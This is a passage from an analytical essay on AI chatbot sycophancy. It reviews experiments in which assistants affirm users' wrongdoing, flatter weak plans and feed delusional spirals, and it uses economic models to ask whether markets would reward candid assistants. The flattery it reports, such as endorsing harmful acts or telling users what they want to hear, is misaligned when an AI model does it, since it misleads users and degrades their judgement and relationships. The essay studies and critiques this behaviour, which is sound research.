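A sycophancy label is harder to use in this way. It warns that the chatbot may agree with the user but doesn't identify where it has. The user would also have to argue against her own position. Participants in the political experiment could resist the chatbot by defending their opinions, while those in the dispute experiment had to consider that they might have wronged a friend. The experiments differ in too many ways to single out one cause, but how specific the label was may be an important one.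 Neither experiment tested a banner saying the chatbot had been instructed to side with the user. Such a banner might work better in the laboratory than in real life, because when a commercial assistant has become sycophantic through training, there is no such instruction to disclose.

Teaching people about AI in general may not solve the problem either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson about AI did not reduce people's reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. They suggest that a warning may even increase reliance by making people feel that they understand the system. Another possible obstacle is the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

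### Knowing about flattery and resisting it

The linguist Dan Jurafsky, senior author of a large study of sycophantic advice in *Science*, says that users "are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways" (HealthDay, *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?*, 2026). He says his team was surprised that users don't know the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

The first half of this is right about praise, and probably about assistants in general, which have a reputation for flattery. But people who know that assistants flatter may still think a particular biased judgement is fair. In Jurafsky's own study, participants called the sycophantic and the non-sycophantic assistant objective equally often. The warning labels also reduced trust slightly, which suggests that they gave some people information they didn't have or weren't using.

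The second half is more convincing, because users are unlikely to notice the effect on themselves. The woman who missed the wedding would have to know how she would have felt after a candid reply to tell whether the reply she got had made her more stubborn. Researchers measure the effect by giving different replies to different groups and comparing the averages. A single user has only her own conversation to go on, and her greater certainty feels to her like a conclusion she has reached.

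Someone who recognises insincere flattery may still be influenced by it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research by Chan and Sengupta on flattery between people, in which it continued to shape behaviour after people had recognised it as insincere. A user who tries to discount the assistant's opinion might also discount it too much or too little, as a small calculation can illustrate.

Suppose the teacher thinks her plan is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A candid adviser would approve of 80 per cent of sound plans and 20 per cent of unsound ones. Its approval is four times as likely if the plan is sound, so hearing it should raise her confidence from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose that the assistant approves automatically in a share *s* of its replies and judges candidly in the rest. Its approval then multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by

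(*s* + 0.8(1 − *s*)) / (*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)).

If *s* is one half, the result is 1.5 and her confidence should rise to 60 per cent, but if *s* is nine tenths, the result is about 1.07 and her confidence should rise only to 52 per cent. She cannot work out which figure applies from a warning that the assistant may agree with her even when she is wrong.

Her error grows if she keeps asking. Suppose the assistant approves of everything, but she assumes that it does so automatically only half the time and treats each reply as fresh evidence. Ten approving replies each multiply her odds by 1.5, which raises them by a factor of about 58. She is then 98 per cent sure of the plan, though she has learned nothing about it. She might revise her estimate of *s* as the approvals accumulate, but a candid adviser could also approve every time if the plan were very good, and she hopes that it is.

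In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled "delusional spiralling", in which users become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs over long conversations. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning one who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In each round, the user states an opinion, the chatbot either replies impartially or picks the response that most confirms that opinion, and the user updates. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* reports the results of 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot always flattered, half of the users became more than 99 per cent confident of something false. Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter were considerably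 less likely to spiral, but some still did.

The researchers treat their ideal user as an upper limit on human robustness, so they expect real people to do worse. Simulation can't establish this, because real people also do things the model leaves out, such as losing interest or asking a friend. One real case fits the pattern. According to The Decoder, an accountant named Eugene Torres came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe, even though he had recognised that the chatbot was flattering him.

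Sycophantic advice doesn't always make people more extreme, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the ordinary chatbot moved participants' choices away from their initial leanings and towards the middle, even though it favoured those leanings in what it mentioned. The researchers used a more sycophantic chatbot to test whether this was because people are immune to sycophancy. This chatbot had no significant moderating effect, and on average its users chose much as the control group did, so people weren't immune. The stronger sycophancy seems to have harmed them by withholding a correction that the ordinary chatbot supplied, rather than by pushing them further in the direction they already leaned. Users whose opinions stay the same have no change of mind to make them suspicious.

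## Do people prefer the flattering assistant?

Sycophancy may be a hidden defect, which buyers would reject if they could see it, or a wanted feature, which they would choose even if they saw it. The woman who missed her sister's wedding may have wanted to hear that she wasn't a bad person, and if so, the reply gave her what she wanted. The teacher wanted to know whether a cargo bike shop would survive, and being called a born entrepreneur didn't tell her. Better information should lead buyers away from a hidden defect, but it may not deter them from a wanted feature and may even help them find it.

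### How much more assistants approve than people do

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Jurafsky and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, approved of what users had done or planned to do. It then tested the effects of such approval on 2,405 people.

The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. People on r/AmITheAsshole describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had blamed.

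On the advice questions, people approved of the user's action in 39 per cent of cases, while the models approved in about 87 per cent. The models also sided with 51 per cent of the Reddit posters and approved of 47 per cent of the harmful acts. One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the top reply on Reddit was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The models disagreed on other cases. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) describes a user who kept someone waiting on a video call for half an hour for fun, which some models criticised as hurtful and others treated as setting a boundary.

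The study's headline claim, repeated in news reports, is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, but the figure is in percentage points. On the advice questions, the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39 per cent, or more than twice as high. A 48 per cent increase would have put the models at only 58 per cent. A chart caption in The Decoder confirms this reading, placing the models between 38 and 55 percentage points above the human baseline. For the Reddit posts, a relative increase can't be calculated because the researchers selected posts for which the human rate was zero. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the calculation also uses a human rate of zero for the harmful acts, although the paper gives no human figure for them.

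In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title but reports only 1,604 participants, the researchers say that for the advice questions and the harmful acts they counted only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. This left a median of 885 advice replies per model, fewer than a third of the total, though they report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. For the Reddit posts, the models could answer only that the poster was or wasn't in the wrong, so a model answering at random would have sided with about half of the posters. The 51 per cent shows that the models often missed a fault that the forum saw, but the advice questions are better evidence that they lean towards the user. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

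### What one flattering conversation did

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum. The forum had blamed the original poster in each case, but GPT-4o had not. Participants, who didn't know the forum's verdict, read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The flattering chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so it wasn't unusually flattering.

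People who talked to the flattering chatbot about their own conflicts rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who talked to the other chatbot. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 2.04 points for being in the right and 1.45 for willingness to repair the situation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received the disapproving reply, 75 per cent of letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent among those who had received the flattering reply.

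Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They trusted the flattering assistant's competence and integrity 6 to 9 per cent more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. A company that chose between the two versions using these ratings would have released the flattering one, even though it made people less willing to apologise.

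However, a flattering AI can make users surer that they were right even if they have a fairly low opinion of AI advice. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who thought a person had written it trusted the writer more and thought the reply was better, but flattery affected judgement of the dispute to the same degree in both groups.

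### Flattery compared with criticism and with neutrality

Each participant in these experiments saw only one kind of reply, so none of them chose flattery over candour. They rated the replies they got, and the difference in ratings between groups depends on what the comparison group saw. In the live conversations, the non-sycophantic chatbot was critical rather than neutral. The researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint.

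The choice matters because nobody had judged who was right in the participants' own conflicts. In the imagined disputes, the critical reply matched the forum's verdict. But some people who recalled a real conflict were presumably in the right, and the critical chatbot disapproved of them anyway. Suppose the woman who missed the wedding had left out that her sister chose the seating plan to humiliate her. She could reasonably give a chatbot that condemned her a low rating for quality, and that rating would not show that she likes flattery.

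The experiments compared the flatterer only with a critic, so the 1.04-point gap could mean that the flatterer made people surer of themselves, that the critic made them less sure, or both. The *Science* version acknowledges the lack of a neutral condition and explains that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This suggests that neutrality is hard to produce when a user is waiting to hear whether she did wrong.

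*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues), a set of five studies with 3,075 participants, did use a neutral chatbot. A model wrote each reply without instructions to take a side, and a second pass removed any remaining validation. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This result and the one in *Science* can both be right, because blame and perspective-taking are different from willingness to apologise. But this result gives some reason to think that part of the effect in *Science* came from the critical chatbot.

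People still favoured the sycophantic chatbot when it was compared with a neutral one, so relief at avoiding a hostile critic can't fully explain the preference. Among 391 people who discussed a personal situation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot gave it higher ratings for emotional support (Cohen's *d* of 0.54) and for esteem support, which means recognising the user's strengths (0.73). For esteem support, a random user of the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the neutral one about 70 times in 100. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much useful information they thought they had received.

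### When more flattery stops helping

Buyers usually choose among assistants as companies release them, so it is also useful to include an unmodified assistant in the comparison. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They told a mildly sycophantic version to acknowledge the user's view before raising concerns, and a strongly sycophantic version to agree even against the facts. The default version received none of these instructions.

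When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right on 82 per cent of questions by the end of the exchange, the default on 60 per cent, the mildly sycophantic version on 45 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one on 9 per cent. On a general knowledge test without any pressure, all four versions scored 53 or 54 per cent, so a buyer who saw only those scores could not tell them apart.

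Naveed and Fain then asked 200 people to discuss with one of the versions three debatable proposals, such as making a four-day working week standard. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 0.78 points below the default for respect, 0.64 below it for satisfaction and 0.52 below it for trust. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any measure. The strongly sycophantic version scored 0.03 points above the default for respect and 0.12 below it for satisfaction. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small advantage, but there is no sign of a large one.

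This may be because the default is already sycophantic. In a test where a model unaffected by the user's stated opinion would agree with it half the time, the default agreed 72 per cent of the time and the objective version 55 per cent. If other assistants resemble this one, a company would lose approval by making its product more candid but would gain little by making it flatter more.

Another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and revised them using feedback from one of the versions. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default. An automated grader detected no difference in the quality of the final emails. The more candid assistant therefore offered no visible benefit to offset being less pleasant, at least in a task that many participants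 could probably do without help. The difference might have been larger if participants had been revising a weak business plan.

Too much flattery can also reduce approval. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) compares critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic replies. An affirmative reply supports the user politely and within limits, a sycophantic one takes the user's side and praises them, and a hyper-sycophantic one glorifies their view. In the study, 501 people rated replies about personal conflicts and 502 rated replies about conflicts at work. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical reply to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell at both sycophantic levels. The fall was especially clear for conflicts at work. Perceived warmth also mostly peaked at the affirmative level, but it rose again for hyper-sycophantic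 replies when the conflict was about a personal relationship.

This is compatible with the results in *Science*. People can prefer flattery to criticism and still like moderate support more, but an experiment can't detect this unless it includes a moderately supportive reply. The neutral chatbot that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues built doesn't test this either, because they removed even the mild validation that an affirmative reply contains. People may therefore most like a kind of assistant that neither group offered to its participants.

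Yu and Rau's participants were also better placed to object to flattery than most users. They judged conflicts the researchers described to them, so they had less reason to want a particular verdict. The published statistics suggest that each person rated about ten replies, so they could have compared different levels of flattery. For every reply, they also answered questions about sycophancy, including whether the assistant was "just telling me what I wanted to hear". Someone who has just considered that question may well trust a flattering reply less. The warning labels had a much smaller effect on trust, perhaps because they gave people nothing to compare.

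Assistants differ in how sycophantic they are. Yu and Rau had ten current models respond to 20 real conflicts, then had models score the replies for sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, each averaging above 4.30 on a seven-point scale. The models' ratings were not calibrated in quite the same way as people's, but they suggest that a buyer who wants moderate support has some choice, if she can find out which assistant provides it.

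### Comfort as something worth buying

Only one of these experiments let people choose after trying the alternatives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them. Participants had three exchanges with each, without knowing which was which, and then chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

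People who chose the flattering chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The participants seem to have chosen differently because they wanted different things, some company and others an opinion. The 45.4 per cent who preferred the neutral or the challenging chatbot would be a large group of customers for a candid product.

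It is reasonable to want to feel understood in a conversation. Yu and Rau point out that validation isn't a fault in itself and that moderate validation can make an assistant seem warmer and more competent. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, notes that users in mental health contexts experience kind, validating chatbots as positive. A woman upset that her sister won't speak to her may need to calm down before she can think about her own part in the quarrel, and an assistant that starts with her faults might only make her end the conversation.

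An assistant can comfort her without being sycophantic. It can acknowledge that an evening beside a former boyfriend would have been painful, which is plausible from what she has told it. But if it tells her she was right to stay away, it is judging her decision after hearing only one side. Many replies do both in the same paragraph, so the ratings in these experiments can't separate how much a user valued the sympathy from how much she valued the verdict.

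But people don't necessarily go to an assistant for comfort. In another study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be from an AI system or from someone close to them. They rated emotional and esteem support as much more important when it came from a person, but valued information about equally from either. A user may therefore come for advice, receive reassurance as well, and want sycophancy by the end of the conversation even if she would not have asked for it at the start.

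The longer-run drawbacks of a flattering assistant are harder to see than the comfort it gives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, with participants in the chatbot groups having up to 12 conversations about personal matters. People using the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, and felt more understood by it, than people using the neutral one. They did not spend less time with others, but they reported lower satisfaction with their real social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that the chatbot came close to matching friends and family at making people feel understood, which made ordinary company seem less rewarding. On average, participants with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points.

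The effect on satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use. But the results of a separate experiment are consistent with it. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (*d* = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (*d* = 0.26).

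A user can judge how comforting a reply is as soon as she reads it, so comfort is an experience quality. She can't easily judge the harm, because she won't trace a slightly dull dinner with friends to the assistant she has been confiding in. Sycophancy can therefore be a feature that users want but that has a hidden defect. For a few users, the harm may be much worse. *Characterizing the spiral* argues that feeling understood can itself draw a person into a delusion, whichever belief the chatbot is validating.

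### What better information would change

The high ratings for flattery have at least three possible explanations. Users may think the flattering assistant is a better adviser, they may want comfort and know they are getting it, or they may dislike the way candid assistants express disagreement. Users would respond differently to better information in each case.

There is good evidence that flattery deceives some people about quality. Participants in the *Science* experiments rated the flatterer higher on competence as well as kindness, and often described it as fair or honest. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, flattery also had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expected of AI. If deception is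 the main reason people prefer flattering assistants, credible information about which assistants flatter should change what people buy. Cheng and colleagues made a similar suggestion in the preprint, comparing a user who discovers sycophancy to someone who learns that a friend's praise was insincere.

By the time the study appeared in *Science*, the researchers had concluded that market forces alone were unlikely to solve the problem. The two statements are consistent if sycophancy rarely becomes visible without outside help. They also allow for the possibility that visibility isn't enough, because some users want to be comforted. Such users could use a ranking of assistants by sycophancy to choose the most sycophantic one. They already know roughly how much an assistant flatters them but not how it affects them, so information about the effects might be more useful to them, though even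 that may not persuade them. In KIOS's report, the computer scientist Ishtiaque Ahmed, who was not involved in the research, compares sycophantic AI to social media, which also keeps people coming back with personalised feedback.

Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both how much each version of the assistant agreed and how it spoke, so they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way it was expressed. A respectful, warmer version of the objective assistant might have scored as well as the default. They also caution that their results don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, which remains an open question because they measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks.

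Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of tone by writing flattering and critical replies in both a warm and a machine-like style. In ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, co-author Cinoo Lee says that a more neutral delivery of the same content "made no difference". That is correct for how far people thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, but not for moral trust. The published coefficients suggest that the flattering reply led on moral trust by about 0.6 points when both replies were machine-like and by almost nothing when both were warm, although the estimate of this change is very imprecise. A warmer tone may therefore help a critical assistant regain some trust. But Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues gave all three of their chatbots the same instructions on tone, and a majority of people still chose the sycophantic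 one, so tone is unlikely to fully explain the preference.

If people care about how an assistant delivers candid answers, publishing scores for candour alone could backfire. A buyer who switched to the top-ranked assistant might find it cold, go back to her old one, and conclude that honest assistants are unpleasant. She would need to know which candid assistants people also like using, and publishing that information would give companies a reason to build them.

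An experiment could distinguish between the three explanations. Each user would receive a flattering and a candid reply to her own question, along with an independent judgement of which advice was sounder, and then say which assistant she would pay for. If the teacher switched to the candid assistant after reading an accountant's opinion of her plan, the flattery had misled her. If she switched only when the same criticism was worded more gently, she had objected to the tone. If she still chose the flattering assistant, she was paying for comfort.

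## When does public information make a market punish a hidden defect?

A flattering assistant can cost its maker money even if most users never notice the flattery, as long as some of them hear about it from a newspaper, a tester or a friend and switch to a competitor. How many have to leave before flattery becomes unprofitable depends on what the company gains from it and what it would lose if people found out.

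### What a reputation is worth

Suppose a cannery spends €1.00 on a tin of good tuna and sells it for €1.10. It could use poor fish for €0.60 and charge the same, because customers can't judge the tuna until they have opened the tin. Doing this for a year would save €0.40 a tin. If customers then found out and never came back, the cannery would lose its 10-cent profit on each tin every year from then on. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that stream of profit is worth €2.00 today. A cannery that expects customers to find out therefore stays honest. But if the chance of exposure is only 10 per cent, the expected loss is €0.20, and cheating pays. A seller keeps quality high when

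chance of exposure × value of the business lost > gain from cutting quality.

In this example, the chance of exposure has to be more than 20 per cent. If exposure drove away only half the customers, it would have to be more than 40 per cent.

In the classic version of this argument, *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) assume that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and none forgets. Even this doesn't guarantee quality. If competition has pushed the price of good tuna down to the €1.00 it costs to produce, the cannery makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing if it cheats and its customers leave. Buyers who want good quality therefore have to pay somewhat more than it costs to produce. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains this premium as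 a return on an investment, since a new firm has to sell good products cheaply until buyers learn that they are good.

Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know which firm made the product. If they don't, a firm that cuts quality damages the sales of the whole industry and bears only a small part of the loss. Something similar could happen with AI assistants if users read only that "chatbots flatter people". The model also assumes that a disgraced firm can't start again under a new name, whereas an AI company can retire a model and release another.

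In their model, quality is an experience quality, which customers can judge after using the product, so every cheated customer finds out and can tell others. If word of mouth is imperfect, or if new customers keep arriving who haven't heard about the cheating, cheating becomes more profitable and honest firms need a larger premium. Sycophancy makes this problem worse because many cheated customers don't notice it, so the chance of exposure depends mostly on outsiders.

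The maker of a sycophantic assistant can gain customers as well as save the cost of fixing the problem, because an assistant that flatters may win more approval than a candid one. The cannery saves money on fish, but its sales stay the same as long as nobody finds out.

### How many buyers have to know

Zhang and colleagues study a market in which only some buyers can understand evidence about quality. Their model has two companies, one with a more reliable assistant than the other. Users also have preferences unrelated to quality, such as being used to one company's interface, and *t* measures how strongly these attach them to a provider. The reliable assistant is worth *v* more to each user than its rival, but it has a drawback, *ℓ*, that everybody notices. Only a fraction of buyers, the informed share λ, understand the evidence of reliability and act on it. The others give it no weight.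 Averaged over all users, the perceived advantage of the better product is

λ*v* − *ℓ*.

In the paper, *ℓ* stands for slowness and inconvenience. To apply the model to sycophancy, *ℓ* can stand for the displeasure of being contradicted, though Zhang and colleagues don't propose this. The better product is then the candid assistant, and *v* is the value of its candour, such as what the teacher with the cargo bike plan would gain if the assistant asked about January.

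Write *p*₁ for the candid company's price and *p*₂ for its rival's. The candid company's share of the market is

*s* = 1/2 + (λ*v* − *ℓ* − *p*₁ + *p*₂)/2*t*.

If the two assistants seem equally good and cost the same, each company gets half of the market. Raising the price by 1 loses a company 1/2*t* of the market, so it raises its price only until the extra revenue from the users who stay no longer makes up for the users who leave. This happens when its profit per user equals 2*t* times its market share. If *c* is the extra cost of serving a user with the candid assistant, solving for both prices gives

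*s* = 1/2 + (λ*v* − *ℓ* − *c*)/6*t*,

and the candid company earns 2*ts*² before fixed costs, taking the size of the whole market as 1.

As an illustration, suppose that *v* is 10, *ℓ* is 2, *c* is 1 and *t* is 5. This example holds the informed share fixed and leaves out anything the company spends on proving its quality. A company that flatters as much as its rival gets half of the market and earns 2.50.

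| Informed share λ | Perceived advantage of the candid assistant | Candid company's price | Rival's price | Candid company's market share | Candid company's profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 43% | 1.88 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6.67 | 4.33 | 57% | 3.21 |

When one buyer in ten is informed, the candid company has to charge less than its rival even though its product costs more to run, so it would earn more by flattering. When half of the buyers are informed, candour is more profitable. The company breaks even when the informed share, λ, equals (*ℓ* + *c*)/*v*, which is 0.3 here. Any fixed cost raises this threshold. A development cost of 0.5 for the candid assistant would raise it to about 0.44.

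Users' attachment to a provider, *t*, doesn't appear in the break-even formula, so making it easier to switch would not reduce the number of informed buyers that a candid company needs. Users who can switch easily but can't recognise candour will move to whichever assistant is cheaper or more pleasant. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that easier substitution doesn't necessarily give companies more reason to be reliable.

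### The quality trap

In the model, a user who chooses the candid assistant benefits from it whether or not she understood the evidence beforehand. The benefit is 10, and subtracting 2 for her displeasure and 1 for the extra cost leaves her and the company together better off by 7. When the informed share of users is 0.1, the candid company serves 43 per cent of the market, so its product creates a total net benefit of about 3.0, after a tiny deduction for users whose provider suits them less well. But the company earns 0.62 less than it would by flattering. Neither company will therefore build the candid assistant, even though society would gain from it if it cost less than about 3.0 to develop.

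Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. The only stable outcome is that both companies offer the worse product, although people would be better off overall if one of them offered the better one. In Akerlof's market for used cars, the good cars already exist and their owners withdraw them from sale, whereas here the companies choose not to build the better product because too few buyers will reward it.

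Informing half of the buyers (λ = 0.5) narrows the range of development costs at which a worthwhile candid assistant goes unbuilt, but does not eliminate it. A company facing a flattering rival gains 0.71 from candour before fixed costs, while the total benefit is about 3.9. A candid assistant that costs 2 to develop would therefore be worth having, but no company would build it. If it costs less than 0.62, both companies will build one. Each then earns 2.50 minus the development cost, which is less than it would earn if both flattered, so the companies share an interest in keeping buyers uninformed.

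In the full model, the company with the better product can pay for certification, which raises the share of buyers who are informed. It spends more on certification when many buyers are already informed, because it then sells more at a higher margin and so has more to gain. A candid company therefore has the least reason to pay to explain the evidence where few people understand it. This is a reason for someone else to pay, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that public or industry-funded evaluation could help the whole market.

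The model leaves out several things that matter for sycophancy. Its companies set quality once, so they can't build or lose a reputation. All its users dislike the drawback equally, so a candid company can't do well at a low λ by serving people who prefer a neutral or challenging chatbot. Certification in the model is always truthful.

Uninformed users in the model also infer nothing when a company doesn't publish its test results. In older theories of disclosure, by Grossman and by Milgrom, buyers assume the worst about a silent company because one with good results would publish them. If enough buyers reasoned this way, nearly every company would have to publish. Zhang and colleagues leave out this reasoning because they are interested in what happens when people don't understand the results.

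The model also uses average demand instead of modelling informed and uninformed users separately. With the numbers above, informed users value the candid assistant so highly that the formula gives the company selling it more than 100 per cent of that group. Counting the groups separately at the same prices reduces the company's market share from 43 to 40 per cent when λ is 0.1, and from 57 to 53 per cent when λ is 0.5. The break-even point of 0.3 is therefore not an estimate of what real companies need. The more reliable result is that the required share of informed users rises with the displeasure of being contradicted and falls with the benefit of candour.

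### Sellers and buyers in the laboratory

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports the largest test of how rules and reputation affect hidden quality, an experiment with 936 students. They traded in groups of four sellers and four buyers over 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only a small problem, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved either. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. A buyer who didn't trust the sellers could stay out of the market and take 1.6.

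The researchers varied four conditions. Under liability, the seller had to solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the treatment it actually provided. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. With competition, buyers could choose among all four sellers after seeing their prices.

Standard theory predicts that either liability or verifiability is enough to make the market work perfectly. Verifiability is supposed to work through prices. A seller who charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one makes a profit of 4 on either, so has no reason to choose the wrong one. In theory, buyers will insist on such prices.

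Sellers in the experiment very rarely offered them. Most set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, and often provided it to buyers who needed the expensive one. In the markets without reputation or competition, sellers undertreated buyers at a rate of 60 per cent with verifiability and 53 per cent with no rules. In both cases, buyers traded only about half of the time, and the markets achieved less than 20 per cent of the possible gains from trade. With liability, buyers traded more than 80 per cent of the time, and the markets achieved more than 80 per cent of the possible gains.

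This is discouraging in the case of assistants, because the teacher can see the whole reply on her screen and so is already in much the same position as a buyer with verifiability. Liability works better because it doesn't require the buyer to understand anything. In the numerical example, if a flattering company expected to pay more than 2 per user in compensation, candour would be profitable even if only one buyer in ten were informed. But a court can much more easily establish that a car still doesn't start than that an assistant should have mentioned January.

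Even with no rules, 27 per cent of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Some companies might likewise keep their assistants candid without a market incentive.

Reputation and competition did less than one might hope. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, reprint the results for the markets with competition but no liability:

| Rules and reputation, with competition | Undertreatment | Share of possible gains achieved |
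|---|---|---|
| No verifiability, sellers anonymous | 73% | 13% |
| No verifiability, sellers recognisable | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability, sellers anonymous | 53% | 34% |
| Verifiability, sellers recognisable | 36% | 46% |

Recognising sellers seems to have helped more when buyers could also verify what they had received. But Dulleck and colleagues conclude that reputation had little influence on efficiency over the whole experiment. They also find that competition lowered prices and increased trade, but made the market more efficient only when sellers were liable.

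After each round, buyers learned from their payoff whether the seller had solved their problem. Users of AI assistants rarely learn that much, so reputations based only on users' own experience should be an even weaker check on sycophancy.

However, the experiment didn't test public information, because buyers knew how a seller had treated them but not how that seller had treated anyone else. The game also had a known final round, whereas an AI company expects to stay in business. A good reputation was worthless after that round, so the theory predicted that reputation would have almost no effect.

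Results for experience goods are more encouraging. Dulleck and colleagues describe experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which reputation did make sellers supply better quality, and competition raised quality further. It made no difference whether buyers knew only their own history with a seller or every seller's full record. Customers' own experience may be enough when they can judge quality for themselves, and published records matter more when they can't.

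Some evidence suggests that published ratings can also help in a credence market. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved outcomes for customers, but letting customers diagnose the fault themselves did not. The effect of ratings depends on what users reward, so if they give higher ratings to an assistant that flatters them, published ratings will direct new customers to it.

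### Grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant hygiene is a well-known case of a government making hidden quality public. Diners usually can't see the kitchen, and someone who falls ill two days later may not know which meal was responsible. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent.

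*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) casts doubt on the last result. It extended the hospital data and found that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades came in, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same analysis showed the same apparent improvement in other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading. This doesn't disprove the effects on inspection scores or customers' choices. But scores could have risen without kitchens becoming safer, because inspectors may grade more generously when a bad grade can ruin a business.

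Other cities give some reason for this suspicion. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego received an A, so the grade gave diners almost no information. In New York, a good score was a poor predictor of how clean the restaurant would be at a later inspection. Letter grades are very easy to understand, and diners see them on the door when choosing where to eat, but they can still fail if the inspection behind them is inaccurate or out of date.

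### Telling buyers what an AI is trying to do

In Erlei's version of the game with cheap and expensive treatments, human sellers could delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They could tell it to maximise their own earnings, maximise the combined earnings of seller and buyer, or treat both fairly, or they could give it no stated objective. Buyers saw each seller's prices and whether the seller had delegated, and some also saw the objective.

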